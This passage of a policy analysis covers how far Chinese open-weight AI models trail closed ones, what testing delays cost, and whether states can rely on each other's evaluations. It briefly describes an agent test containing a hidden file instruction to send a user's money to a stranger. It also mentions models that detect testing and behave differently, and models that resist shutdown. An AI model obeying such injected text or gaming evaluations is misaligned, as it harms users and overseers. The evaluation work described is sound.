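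| **UK AISI** | Attacks on whole simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

Some of the spread comes from developers training for well-known tests. GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than Opus 4.6 on CAISI's private programming test, although Z.ai had ranked it above the newer Opus 4.7. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of 4–6 months on public benchmarks and 8–10 months on private ones. Clark suspected that Moonshot had also tuned K3 to benchmarks and that this had somewhat weakened its performance elsewhere.

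Task length also matters. GLM-5.2 did better at separate hacking problems than at chaining many steps into an attack. UK AISI treats its results on simulated networks as weaker evidence, because it has only a few of these networks and can't tell whether a stalled model lacked hacking skill or lost track of a long plan.

A model can also trail the leading closed ones by only a few months and still be much less capable. GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months, with a score of 51, but Claude Fable 5, released a week before GLM-5.2, scored 60. When closed models improve quickly, as they did in 2026, a three-month lag means a larger gap in ability than it used to.

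### What users prefer

User ratings tend to show the smallest gap, and they are hard to convert into a lag in months. *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (Tao, 2026) reports that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the leading American model 2.7% ahead of its Chinese rival in March. The ratings came from Arena, where people choose between two models' answers. If the top model was rated around 1,500, a 2.7% lead was about 40 points, and people would have preferred its answers to its rival's only about 56% of the time.

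K3 did even better with users in July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that it ranked above Opus 4.8 for text and beat both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at building the visible parts of websites. But Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that Fable 5 led K3 by 92 points on GDPval-AA, a test of professional knowledge work. On the usual rating scale, that lead means Fable 5 would win about 63% of comparisons. K3 was also well behind in the hacking tests by UK AISI and CAISI.

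People who looked at different results therefore reached very different conclusions about K3. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote a report called "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz thought the model was at least four months behind and guessed six. Evaluation agreements are mainly about dangerous abilities, so a hacking test is a better guide than a vote on website design.

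### The newest figures

Moonshot published the weights of K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 4 November 2026. Raschka found that it matched the score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. K3 had been 95 days behind at its release, and DeepSeek-R1 130 days behind in January 2025. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind when it came out on 1 December.

The gap grows again between releases. By 3 December nobody had published a better open model than K3.1 Pro, so the gap had risen to 93 days. Around June, Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026) had extended a trend line on one Artificial Analysis index and projected that the gap would reach zero that day. Doubleword didn't take the forecast seriously, because the average gap across 18 benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months. *Open models lag state-of-the-art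 closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) also found no steady narrowing. Epoch AI's average was three months in October 2025 and four for January to May 2026.

For hacking, the gap is longer. In October, Barry estimated it at 6–7 months using GLM-5.3 (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that Moonshot's new model performed about as well as a closed model from June on three new simulated networks, a gap of about five months. The institute had measured a gap of 6–10 months through most of 2025 and 4–7 months in July 2026, and it thinks the gap has broadly held since.

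The danger can grow even if the gap stays the same, because open models keep reaching levels that closed ones reached a few months before. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. Lower prices can also offset some of open models' weakness. A long attack on a simulated network cost UK AISI about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Claude.

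A reasonable working estimate is that open-weight and foreign models trail the leading closed ones by three months in general ability and by five or six months in hacking. Neither figure is a reliable guide for biological weapons, where the gap could be quite different.

### How widely people use Chinese open models

According to Mozilla, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in August 2026 were Chinese and open-weight, and an eighth was open-weight but not Chinese. OpenRouter is a marketplace where developers can use many companies' models through one account. The ranking counts tokens, but DeepSeek also overtook Google in number of requests on 3 August, ending Google's 51-week lead.

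OpenRouter's figures cover only the traffic that passes through it, so they leave out people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly and companies that buy access from OpenAI, Anthropic or a cloud provider. This probably makes Chinese models look more popular than they are, especially since people who shop around on a marketplace are likely to care about price. Counting tokens adds to the effect, because cheap models are attractive for bulk work. But the figures also exclude everyone who runs downloaded weights on their own machines, as Hugging Face did after the July intrusion.

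A survey by Mozilla and SlashData found that 79% of developers used open models and 71% used closed ones, with half using both. Open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, mainly because they were harder to deploy. The survey figures do not separate Chinese models from others.

In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that Chinese open-weight models were widely used across the American economy but that much of this use was hard to track. American companies help spread them. Tao reported, for example, that Amazon began offering GLM-5.3 to its cloud customers in October. A testing framework that leaves out open-weight models therefore misses a good deal of what American businesses run, though the exact share is unknown.

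### Distillation, chips and original research

Whether the gap will last depends on what causes it. If Chinese developers keep up mainly by copying, American companies could lengthen the gap by catching the copiers. If chips are the main constraint, export controls could lengthen it. If Chinese researchers are finding better methods themselves, neither measure would have much effect.

According to Quartz, Amodei sees chip controls as the most direct way to stop rival states from building stronger models, and thinks distillation weakens those controls by letting Chinese developers extract abilities they would otherwise need more chips to produce. The House Homeland Security Committee attributes much of China's "apparent progress" to American models.

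Nathan Lambert doubts that K3 learned much from Fable 5, which is reasonable given the dates, but K3 could still have benefited from years of distillation from older Claude and GPT models. Mowshowitz called K3 "somewhat distilled", which seems about right. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that distillation might also explain K3's poor hacking results. This is plausible because the public versions of American models refuse a lot of hacking work, so a developer copying them would collect few good examples of it.

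GLM-5.3 is harder to explain that way. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai as saying that the model used the same base as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training", the training that follows the main run. The model's score on ExploitBench more than doubled in about two months. Z.ai's statement does not identify whose data produced the improvement.

A developer catching up needs fewer chips than the leader did, though chips clearly matter. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations and that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with 6.6 × 10²⁵, about 11 times as many. K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 to GPT-5's 150. The GPT-5 estimate is speculative, but even if it is several times too high, K2.5 took much less compute to train. Better methods and distillation could both have reduced the compute it needed.

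*Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in November that the gap could grow to as much as nine months under tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation. Funding problems could also widen it. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert expected Chinese open-weight labs to run into them before their rivals, perhaps by the end of the year, with the effect on their models showing three to nine months later. These are forecasts, and K3.1 Pro's short gap in November doesn't yet show either effect. Designing an agreement that works only if the gap grows would be unwise.

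### What a testing delay costs

A simple calculation shows how much of its lead a cooperating developer would give up. Suppose it could release a model as soon as training ends, but has to wait for testing. A non-cooperating developer publishes an equally capable model after the full gap has passed, whatever the first developer does. Then, counting each month as 30 days:

lead remaining = gap − testing delay

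| | 30-day delay | 90-day delay |
|---|---|---|
| **Six-month gap** | 180 − 30 = 150 days | 180 − 90 = 90 days |
| **Three-month gap** | 90 − 30 = 60 days | 90 − 90 = 0 days |

If the gap is six months, a developer that cooperates keeps five-sixths of its lead after a 30-day delay and half of it after 90 days. This is a reason to start with whoever is willing. The American framework's 30-day review would use up little of the lead, and a group of allies could investigate more fully without waiting for China and still be ahead. The figures also support Amodei's apparent view that the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

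If the lead is three months, a 30-day delay leaves two months of it, but a 90-day delay uses it all. Supporters of voluntary testing could fairly conclude that tests should be short. Supporters of an equal treatment rule would answer that Moonshot should have to wait too, which would preserve the American lead in any market that applied the rule. A lead this short also strengthens the case for a bargain between the United States and China, since Beijing could delay Moonshot's release everywhere. An allied agreement or an open body would be weaker unless China joined or Moonshot needed the members' markets.

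Time spent testing also shortens the warning defenders get. If open models trail closed ones by three months and testers report a dangerous ability only at the end of a 90-day test, defenders hear about it on the day an equally dangerous open model appears. Testers could avoid this by warning defenders as soon as they find the ability, or by giving them early access to the model.

The delay could shorten the developer's lead by more than the table shows if it also stopped the developer from using the model to build the next one. Delaying three generations in a row by 30 days each would put the developer 90 days behind schedule, which would halve a six-month lead and eliminate a three-month one.

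Waiting for tests could also shrink the American lead by less than the table shows. A rival that depends on distilling the finished model can't start until that model goes on sale, so delaying the release would delay the rival too and preserve the lead. The more Amodei is right about distillation, the less American companies would lose by waiting. If Moonshot and Z.ai are telling the truth about their own research, the full loss in the table applies.

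On the working figures above, a 30-day test would use up only part of the lead in both general ability and hacking. A 90-day test would use up the whole commercial lead but leave two or three months of the lead in hacking. However, the published gaps are measured between public releases, so they already exclude any time that American models spent in review. For example, if Fable 5.1 spent 30 days in government review before its release, K3.1 Pro was 94 days behind it rather than 64.

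## Whether one state can rely on another's test results

If Britain, Japan and the United States each tested a model for 30 days, one after another, the developer would wait 90 days and lose its three-month lead. Under mutual recognition, all three could rely on one 30-day test. The three governments could also save time by testing at the same time, but they would need three teams, and skilled testers are scarce. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) estimates that specialised nonprofits and government institutes probably have only a few hundred full-time staff working on the safety of frontier models.

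A government that accepts a foreign result relies on four things. The foreign institute must have tested the same version of the model for the same ability. Its methods must be similar enough that a model would get about the same score in either country. Its staff must be skilled enough to find any dangerous ability the model has, and they must report it even if the model comes from a company in their own country.

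Governments don't yet agree on what to measure. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that they tend to name the kinds of evaluation they want without stating a threshold. Only two of the twenty jurisdictions, India and Australia (through New South Wales), mention testing whether people can stop or override a system. A foreign report that a model resists shutdown wouldn't match any requirement in the other eighteen.

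### Three joint exercises

The best evidence on whether institutes' methods are comparable comes from three joint exercises by members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In late 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same public tests on Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B. According to the network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the model scored 89.9% on a set of school maths problems in Singapore's run, 94.8% in Britain's and 96.4% in America's. The teams compared code and logs and found they had set different limits on the length of answers and extracted the final answers differently. After they fixed these differences, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

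Scores on a reading test ranged from 73.3 in Britain to 82.7 in the United States, this time because of prompting choices rather than a bug. The American team had told the model to reason step by step and had spent longer tuning its instructions. If this had been a test of a dangerous ability with a threshold of 80, only the American score would have exceeded it.

The second exercise, in February 2025, looked at whether safeguards hold in different languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) advises testers who use a language model as a judge to try different judges, wordings and prompt languages before relying on its judgments.

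The third exercise, published in July 2025, tested agents. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* calls it the Network's largest so far, with nine languages, about 1,500 tasks and about 1,200 tools. One strand tested a large closed model and a smaller open-weight one for fraud and leaks of private information. For example, an agent might have to refuse to find a fake passport, or ignore a hidden instruction in a file that told it to send the user's money to a stranger. The other strand gave hacking tasks to two open models.

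| Member | Fraud and leaks | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| **Singapore** | Led the strand and ran the main tests | – |
| **United Kingdom** | – | Led the strand and ran tests |
| **Australia** | Checked the English grading, translated, graded | Ran tests, analysed results |
| **EU AI Office** | – | Ran tests, analysed results |
| **France** | Contributed tasks, translated, graded, tried another model and another prompt for the judge | – |
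| **South Korea** | Checked the English grading, translated, graded, tried other settings and models | Analysed results |
| **Japan** | Checked the English grading, translated, graded | – |
| **Kenya** | Wrote ten fraud tasks with their tools, translated, graded | Analysed results |
| **Canada** | Translated, graded | Analysed results |

*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that the closed model behaved safely in 33–57% of the fraud and leak tasks, depending on the language, and the open-weight model in 14–35%. The rate of safe behavior was slightly higher in English overall, but only for the closed model. Each model attempted 156 tasks per language once each, so a score near 50% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way. Some of the spread also comes from translation. If a translator changed a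 name in a task but not in the accompanying tool, the tool would fail.

Two language models graded the agents alongside human annotators. One disagreed with the humans on 15–36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23–41%. The model graders did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and were too lenient in most languages. When a user told an agent to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one, they classed the request as harmless. A Kenyan ministry that accepted foreign results graded this way would probably think the agents were safer than they were.

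Changing the settings had less effect than the testers expected. South Korea's institute varied the closed model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, and saw no significant difference in safety. In the hacking strand, a higher temperature worsened one model's results but not the other's. Changing the prompt or removing a tool made little difference, and raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million per attempt produced almost no extra successes. The choice of benchmark mattered most. But UK AISI warned that stronger models might make better use of the extra tokens, and GLM-5.3's jump from 4% to 52% in Japan shows how much settings can matter for a newer model.

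Seah and colleagues found that the temperature-sensitive model was Model E, but UK AISI named Model F in its summary. This is probably a slip, but a foreign government that read only the summary would have adjusted the wrong model.

In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) used the published records of all three exercises to check what each member did. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models. Kenya and Canada have no documented model runs in any of the three, though the records don't show whether they wanted to run any. This matters for recognition because an institute that has never run a test will struggle to spot an error like Singapore's in someone else's results. The United States did not take part in the third exercise, and Adan and colleagues found no later exercise.

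### What the Network has agreed

The Network's members published eight points of agreement and five open questions in February 2026. UK AISI lists them without ranking them, and the table sorts them by the requirements for mutual recognition.

| Needed for recognition | Agreed | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| **The same thing measured** | Set the objective first; consider other languages and cultures | Whether a test needs a "risk model", a theory of how the ability would cause harm; how to test whole systems as well as models |
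| **Comparable methods** | Match settings and elicitation to the purpose; give estimates of uncertainty and use realistic conditions | What to prioritise when time and money are short |
| **Competent testers** | Check the quality of the work, for example by reading transcripts | – |
| **Honest reporting** | Explain methods so that others can repeat them; report each evaluation separately; make the main findings easy to understand | What to keep secret; how flexible report templates should be |

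The gap in the third row is the most serious for recognition. The members agree on how a good tester works, but these points don't include a way to decide whether a particular institute is good enough.

Three members have since offered their own answers to the open questions, according to UK AISI. Singapore's institute wrote about testing systems. France's advised testers to first identify the decision a result will inform, and to start with light tests. Canada's argued for publishing as much as possible about purpose and methods while withholding jailbreaks and the data behind biological, chemical, nuclear and hacking tests. Withholding this material is sensible, but it would prevent other governments from checking the tests they care about most.

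### The November 2026 index

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), produced by the Beijing-based World Internet Conference with contributors from several countries, rates 24 countries on 22 indicators. One indicator covers mutual recognition of certification, cross-border disputes and cross-border enforcement. Fewer than 30% of the countries, or at most seven, have "relatively stable arrangements" in these areas.

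Even seven overstates the number of states that recognise each other's tests. A country can qualify by cooperating on investigations with other countries, ruling on a foreign AI provider and reviewing foreign services before they enter its market, without recognising anyone else's certificates. The only item about recognition is whether the national accreditation body has signed one of the general international agreements among such bodies, and those agreements aren't about frontier AI. The number of states that formally accept each other's frontier test results may well be zero.

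The index also found stable arrangements for red teaming and similar tests in fewer than 40% of the countries, or at most nine of them. The World Internet Conference recommends that governments start by exchanging methods and testing jointly, then "gradually explore mutual recognition of results". The International Network has been working in roughly that order, although China is not a member.

Britain and the European Union would be a natural first pair to rely on each other's test results. *Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) suggested that UK AISI and the EU AI Office could recognise each other's results, use consistent measures and settle who tests which system. The two bodies would keep tests that use sensitive information separate. At the time, the AI Office had not carried out any technical evaluations, so Britain would have had no EU results to recognise.

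### Certificates for security products

Common Criteria is an international standard for testing the security of products such as firewalls and smart cards. More than two dozen governments recognise each other's certificates under it. Common Criteria India's *International Partners* separates the members that issue certificates from those that only accept them. Cyprus joined the second group in July 2025, according to its Digital Security Authority.

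The members limit which certificates they must accept. According to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, published by Germany's cybersecurity agency, BSI, the 2014 version of the arrangement covers certificates based on a shared profile for a type of product. It covers other certificates only up to EAL 2, the second-lowest of seven levels of scrutiny. The previous version went up to EAL 4, so the members narrowed general recognition after more than a decade of experience. The shared profiles come with compulsory test activities, such as those that the ND iTC, an international technical group, writes for network devices. An older text of the arrangement on the Common Criteria Portal also lets a member decline a certificate if accepting it would conflict with its laws or official obligations.

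The two kinds of membership would suit AI well. Kenya, for example, could accept certificates from Britain or Japan while it built up its institute, and start issuing its own certificates later. Members could also write a shared profile for hacking tests, setting the tasks, the number of attempts and the token limit.

The Common Criteria's cap on mutual recognition is harder to copy for AI. States could easily agree to accept one another's automated tests and do their own expert red teaming, but the worst dangers are the ones most likely to need red teaming. A Common Criteria certificate also shows that a particular product met a list of requirements, while AI testers often have to look for abilities that nobody has listed, and anyone can modify an open-weight model after it is certified.

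A smaller agreement may be a better guide. Under ANSSI's *BSZ CSPN Mutual Recognition Agreement*, France and Germany recognise each other's fixed-time certificates, for which testers examine a product within a set period. The participants promise to keep their levels of assurance comparable and to build trust in each other's "technical judgement and competence". A 30-day review of an AI model also depends on what testers choose to try in the time available. Two institutes that work together regularly can judge each other's choices much better than two dozen that meet once or twice a year.

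### Safety data on chemicals

In 1981 the members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, agreed to accept safety data on chemicals from one another's laboratories. The laboratories must follow common test guidelines and the principles of Good Laboratory Practice, which cover how they plan, record and report a study. A second decision, in 1989, limited the duty to accept data to countries with an authority that inspects laboratories and audits studies, according to a Government of Canada document. *Good Laboratory Practice*, from Ireland's accreditation board, INAB, says the system avoids duplicate tests on animals, cuts costs and prevents hidden trade barriers.

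Countries outside the OECD can join in two stages. A country first becomes a provisional adherent and must accept data from OECD members and full adherents, though they don't yet have to accept its data. The OECD explains that three experts then visit to evaluate how the country inspects laboratories, and report to a working group. If the group is satisfied, the country can become a full adherent, and the others must then accept its data too. Argentina, Brazil, India, Malaysia, Singapore, South Africa and Thailand have all become full adherents. Inspectors return to each country every ten years, according to the OECD's *Chemical Safety and Biosafety Progress Report* (2021).

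This system fits AI better than Common Criteria does in one important way. Governments accept the data but still make their own decisions, so one may ban a chemical that another allows. Japan could likewise accept CAISI's logs for a Chinese model and set a stricter limit on its use, without treating the foreign test as proof that the model is safe. The system also checks the testers, which the Network's agreed points leave out.

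The timetable would not work for AI, though. Chemical tests change slowly enough for a visit every ten years to be useful, but an AI institute could lose its best staff or fall behind on elicitation within months. An AI model, unlike a chemical, may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently. And during the provisional stage, a newcomer has to trust the existing members before they trust it. Thailand could accept that in return for easier exports, but China is unlikely to accept American results on those terms. The two countries would probably have to inspect each other at the same time.

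### What a second test adds

Relying on another state's result means giving up a second chance to catch a mistake. Suppose 100 models really have a dangerous ability. Institute A misses it 10% of the time and institute B 20% of the time. If both test every model, the share that gets past them is

missed by both = chance A misses × chance B misses a model that A has missed

| Arrangement | Calculation | Dangerous models missed |
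|---|---|---|
| **Accept A's test alone** | 0.10 | 10 |
| **Accept B's test alone** | 0.20 | 20 |
| **Both test, independent errors** | 0.10 × 0.20 | 2 |
| **Both test, partly shared errors** | 0.10 × 0.60 | 6 |
| **Both test, B misses everything A misses** | 0.10 × 1 | 10 |

If B accepts A's result instead of repeating the test, it lets through eight additional dangerous models when the two tests' errors are independent. When the errors are fully shared, it lets through no additional ones, so repeating the test would have no benefit.

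Real institutes are probably somewhere in between. In the 2025 hacking strand, Britain, Australia and the EU AI Office all used a version of the Cybench benchmark that CAISI had prepared. Across the strand's two benchmarks, the models ran into faults in the test machines on 13–40% of the tasks they failed. UK AISI thought the models could still have solved these tasks another way. But if a fault had made a task impossible, every institute would have recorded the same failure and seemed to confirm the others' results.

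Mutual recognition is difficult because states need similar methods to compare results but different methods to catch one another's mistakes. Both states' institutes could run a short common set of tests, with the second institute spending the rest of its time attacking the model in its own way. Thurnherr and colleagues similarly suggest that two institutes interpret results separately when the methods are uncertain.

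A second test also produces more false alarms. If each institute wrongly flags 5% of harmless models, their errors are independent, and either can block a release, then 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% of harmless models will be blocked. That rate is acceptable when the danger is a biological weapon, but for less serious risks, states would do better to accept one good test.

### When a state tests its own champion

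The calculation assumes that both institutes want to find the danger. China might want Moonshot's models to pass, and the United States might want the same for OpenAI's. An institute could help a model pass without lying, by not testing it very hard. Japan's institute investigated when GLM-5.3 scored 4%, but a tester who wanted the model to pass could have published that score with genuine logs.

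For this reason, governments can rely on a country's report that a model developed there is dangerous much more than on a report that it is safe. If a Chinese institute had reported that Kimi K3 could help someone make a virus, the US government would have had little reason to doubt it. Passing results for a country's own models need more checking, and so do failing results for a rival's.

Foreign observers could watch the tests and read the transcripts. They would notice if the testers skipped a task or ignored a broken tool, and they could ask why nobody had tried a better prompt. They would also learn a good deal about the model, so a company might accept observers from an allied state but not from a rival one.

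Other states could also repeat some of the tests without announcing which. Suppose a government wrongly passes five dangerous domestic models, and foreign institutes retest a random quarter of all models and detect the danger in 80% of the dangerous ones they retest. Each false pass then has a 0.25 × 0.80 = 20% chance of being caught, and the chance of catching at least one of the five is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. A government that wanted other states to recognize its results might not take that risk. But foreign institutes would need access to closed models with the safeguards off, which only the developer can give.

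Several states could each contribute hidden test questions, so that no government knew the whole set in advance. The institute running the test would see all the questions and might pass them on to the company afterwards, so the states would have to replace them regularly. The states would probably refuse to share their most dangerous biological questions.

Technical verification could remove some of the need for trust. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe testing a model inside a secure part of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved. The tester would not see the weights and the developer would not see the questions. The chip could also confirm that the model the company later released was the one tested. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state,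 though they think physical inspections can often make up for missing technology. They also expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to work well. A whistleblower could reveal that managers had told testers to be lenient with a model, which a chip could not detect.

With open-weight models, anyone can check part of this without special hardware. A Chinese institute that tested K3 before its release could have published a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. On 27 July, other institutes could have confirmed that Moonshot had released the weights the institute had tested, and then rerun the tests. Moonshot and the Chinese institute would have known this in advance, which would have made a false pass risky. But the other institutes would have discovered a false pass only after the weights were public.

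## What can be done about developers and states that refuse

States can share test results only if somebody has tested the model, and its developer may not agree to that. A developer refuses when being tested would cost it more than refusing:

refuse if C > L

C is the burden of being tested, including staff time, sales lost during the wait, and the risk that secrets leak or the model fails. L is what the developer would lose by refusing but could keep by cooperating. A government ban on the developer's products adds nothing to L if it applies whether or not the developer cooperates.

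### Closed services and free weights

The table compares two developers with equally capable models. The figures are invented and in millions of dollars. In each case, some foreign governments have closed their markets to untested models.

| | Closed service | Free weights, rule covers only the developer's own service | Free weights, rule also covers hosts and business users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and computing for the tests | 2 | 2 | 2 |
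| Sales lost during a 30-day wait | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Risk of leaks or failure | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| **Cost of being tested (C)** | **20** | **11** | **11** |
| Profit from its own service in those markets | 60 | 4 | 4 |
| Hosting fees and support contracts there | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| **Loss from refusing (L)** | **60** | **4** | **13** |
| **Choice** | Accepts | Refuses | Accepts |

The closed developer would lose $60 million by refusing and save only $20 million, so it agrees to the test. The open-weight developer earns little from its own service abroad, because customers can run the model themselves or rent it from a cloud company. It refuses until the rule also covers the cloud companies that pay it fees and the businesses that pay it for support.

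Market pressure won't work on some developers because they have almost nothing to lose in foreign markets. A university or a state-funded laboratory may not need the revenue, and a company that uses a model only internally has no customers for it.

### Publishing results without an invitation

The cheapest response is to test the model anyway and publish the results. Japan's institute ran its hacking test on GLM-5.3 for an estimated $679. If a developer knows that institutes will publish its model's weaknesses whether or not it cooperates, it can't keep them secret by refusing, so refusing lets it avoid less of C.

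Published results seem to have little effect on customers. CAISI criticised the security of DeepSeek's models in 2025, but DeepSeek still overtook Google on OpenRouter the next year. Customers who care less about price may have paid more attention. A worrying result can also attract users, since some people will want the open model that CAISI rates best at hacking. It is unclear whether any published result has persuaded a reluctant developer to cooperate.

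### Procurement bans

Governments have set their strictest limits on what they buy and use themselves. South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries blocked DeepSeek on their computers in February 2025. Virginia banned it from state devices and networks that month (Office of the Governor of Virginia's *Governor Glenn Youngkin Bans DeepSeek AI on State Devices and State-Run Networks* (2025)). Texas and New York also restricted it, and legislators in Georgia and Kansas introduced bills that would cover other Chinese models (Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025)).

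The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) followed with an order dated 24 July 2026. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) reports that civilian agencies must stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove any they have. An agency with a compelling reason has 60 days to ask the cybersecurity agency CISA for an exception. Counted from 24 July, that period ended on 22 September, four weeks before DHS published the order in the Federal Register.

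DHS ordered the ban because DeepSeek's service might send sensitive data to China, where the authorities could demand it, and because the models might contain malware. It did not cite a dangerous ability or a refusal to be tested, so DeepSeek had no obvious way to avoid the ban by cooperating with CAISI, and the order gave other developers no reason to cooperate either. *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems* (Nagle, 2026) notes that the order was not public until October, so it could not have served as a warning to them before then.

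The ban leaves private businesses and individuals free to use DeepSeek, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). But it also covers other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". A software company that sells to both banks and federal agencies might drop DeepSeek altogether to avoid maintaining two versions. A ban on government purchases can affect business users this way, though there are no figures yet on how many have switched.

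An order that let agencies buy only models that had passed an agreed test would make better use of the same power. It would add to L for every developer whose customers sell to the government, and DeepSeek could become eligible again by passing the test.

### Hosts and cloud companies

In 2025 the Trump administration considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach, Axios reported. Nobody can honestly guarantee that a model is secure, so most hosts would probably have treated these conditions as a ban. The administration was still undecided about Chinese open models in August 2026. By then, Microsoft had put DeepSeek's R1 on its cloud platform, according to Tao.

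Hosts are easier to influence than developers because one model is a small part of a host's business. Suppose a cloud company earns $3 million a year from hosting Moonshot's K3 and faces a 10% chance of a $50 million fine if it hosts an untested model. The expected fine is 0.10 × $50 million = $5 million, so the company would do better to drop K3 or insist that Moonshot get it tested.

A sensible duty on hosts would apply only to the most capable models, since Hugging Face hosts more than two million and could not check them all. The host would confirm that an approved institute had tested the model and compare the file's cryptographic fingerprint, which identifies only exact copies, with that of the tested version. It would take the model down if a later test found a serious danger.

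People can also move the files elsewhere. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models that imitate real people after pressure from payment companies. Two months later 404 Media reported that users had copied more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. K3 is much harder to move and run because it is so large. A hosting rule would still reduce ordinary business use of such a model, but it would do little to stop a determined criminal, particularly if Chinese platforms kept the weights online.

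### Liability for business users

A government could leave the model on the market and make the companies that use it pay for the harm it causes. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. It exempts open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. But a company that builds such software into a product it sells can be liable if the software injures someone, even though the original developer is not.

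The threat of a legal claim has to be large to outweigh the savings. Tao gives prices per million output tokens of $3.96 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and $20 for Claude Opus 5.5. A company that generates a billion tokens a month would save about $192,000 a year by choosing DeepSeek. If the cheaper model added a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a successful claim, the claim would have to exceed about $192 million to outweigh the saving. However, insurers might exclude untested models from their policies, and a company's lawyers may be more cautious than this calculation would justify.

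Courts also find it hard to trace some of the worst harms. If a criminal used GLM-5.3 to attack a hospital, companies using the model legitimately would have done nothing wrong, and the hospital might never learn which model the criminal had used. Liability works better for ordinary product failures than for biological weapons. A law could make liability more useful by protecting business users from some claims if they chose a model that had passed an agreed test.

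### The Entity List and the computing rule

The Commerce Department also considered putting more Chinese developers on its Entity List, according to Axios. American companies need a licence to send controlled technology to a listed company. The department had already listed Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, in January 2025. Zhipu has since released GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, and Amazon's customers can rent GLM-5.3. Listing a company doesn't by itself stop Americans from using weights it has published.

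Chinese companies had avoided some of the controls on chips by renting computing power in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, is meant to close this gap. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule (BIS, 2026).

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains how the rule works:

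- An exporter needs a licence to supply advanced chips if it knows that they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Foreign subsidiaries of those companies count too.
- "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. The limit covers linked data centres together.
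- Data centres already providing this much must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027.
- Exports of these chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand now need a licence as well, with an exception for American-owned buyers.

An H100 is rated at about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. At 40% of their rated 16-bit speed, they would need about a year to perform 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, though training with 8-bit numbers could halve that time. A Chinese developer can therefore still rent enough chips to serve customers or fine-tune a model, but not enough at one site to train a leading model quickly.

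The rule seems likely to hurt Chinese developers. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to unnamed sources cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.5 is already late. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes the pressure as sudden. But these reports came within days of the rule, which gives existing services until February, so the delay to GLM-5.5 was probably caused more by earlier shortages and by OpenAI's and Anthropic's blocks on distillation.

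Slower releases would give defenders more time but would not make Moonshot more willing to be tested, because the rule applies according to where a company is headquartered, regardless of how it behaves. Commerce could change this by offering licences to data centres whose Chinese customers submit their models for testing before release. For a company facing a 12-month wait between models, access to those data centres could be worth far more than access to American customers. But the United States would be supplying computing power to a rival in return for testing the models the rival built with it.

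### Ships from countries outside the treaty

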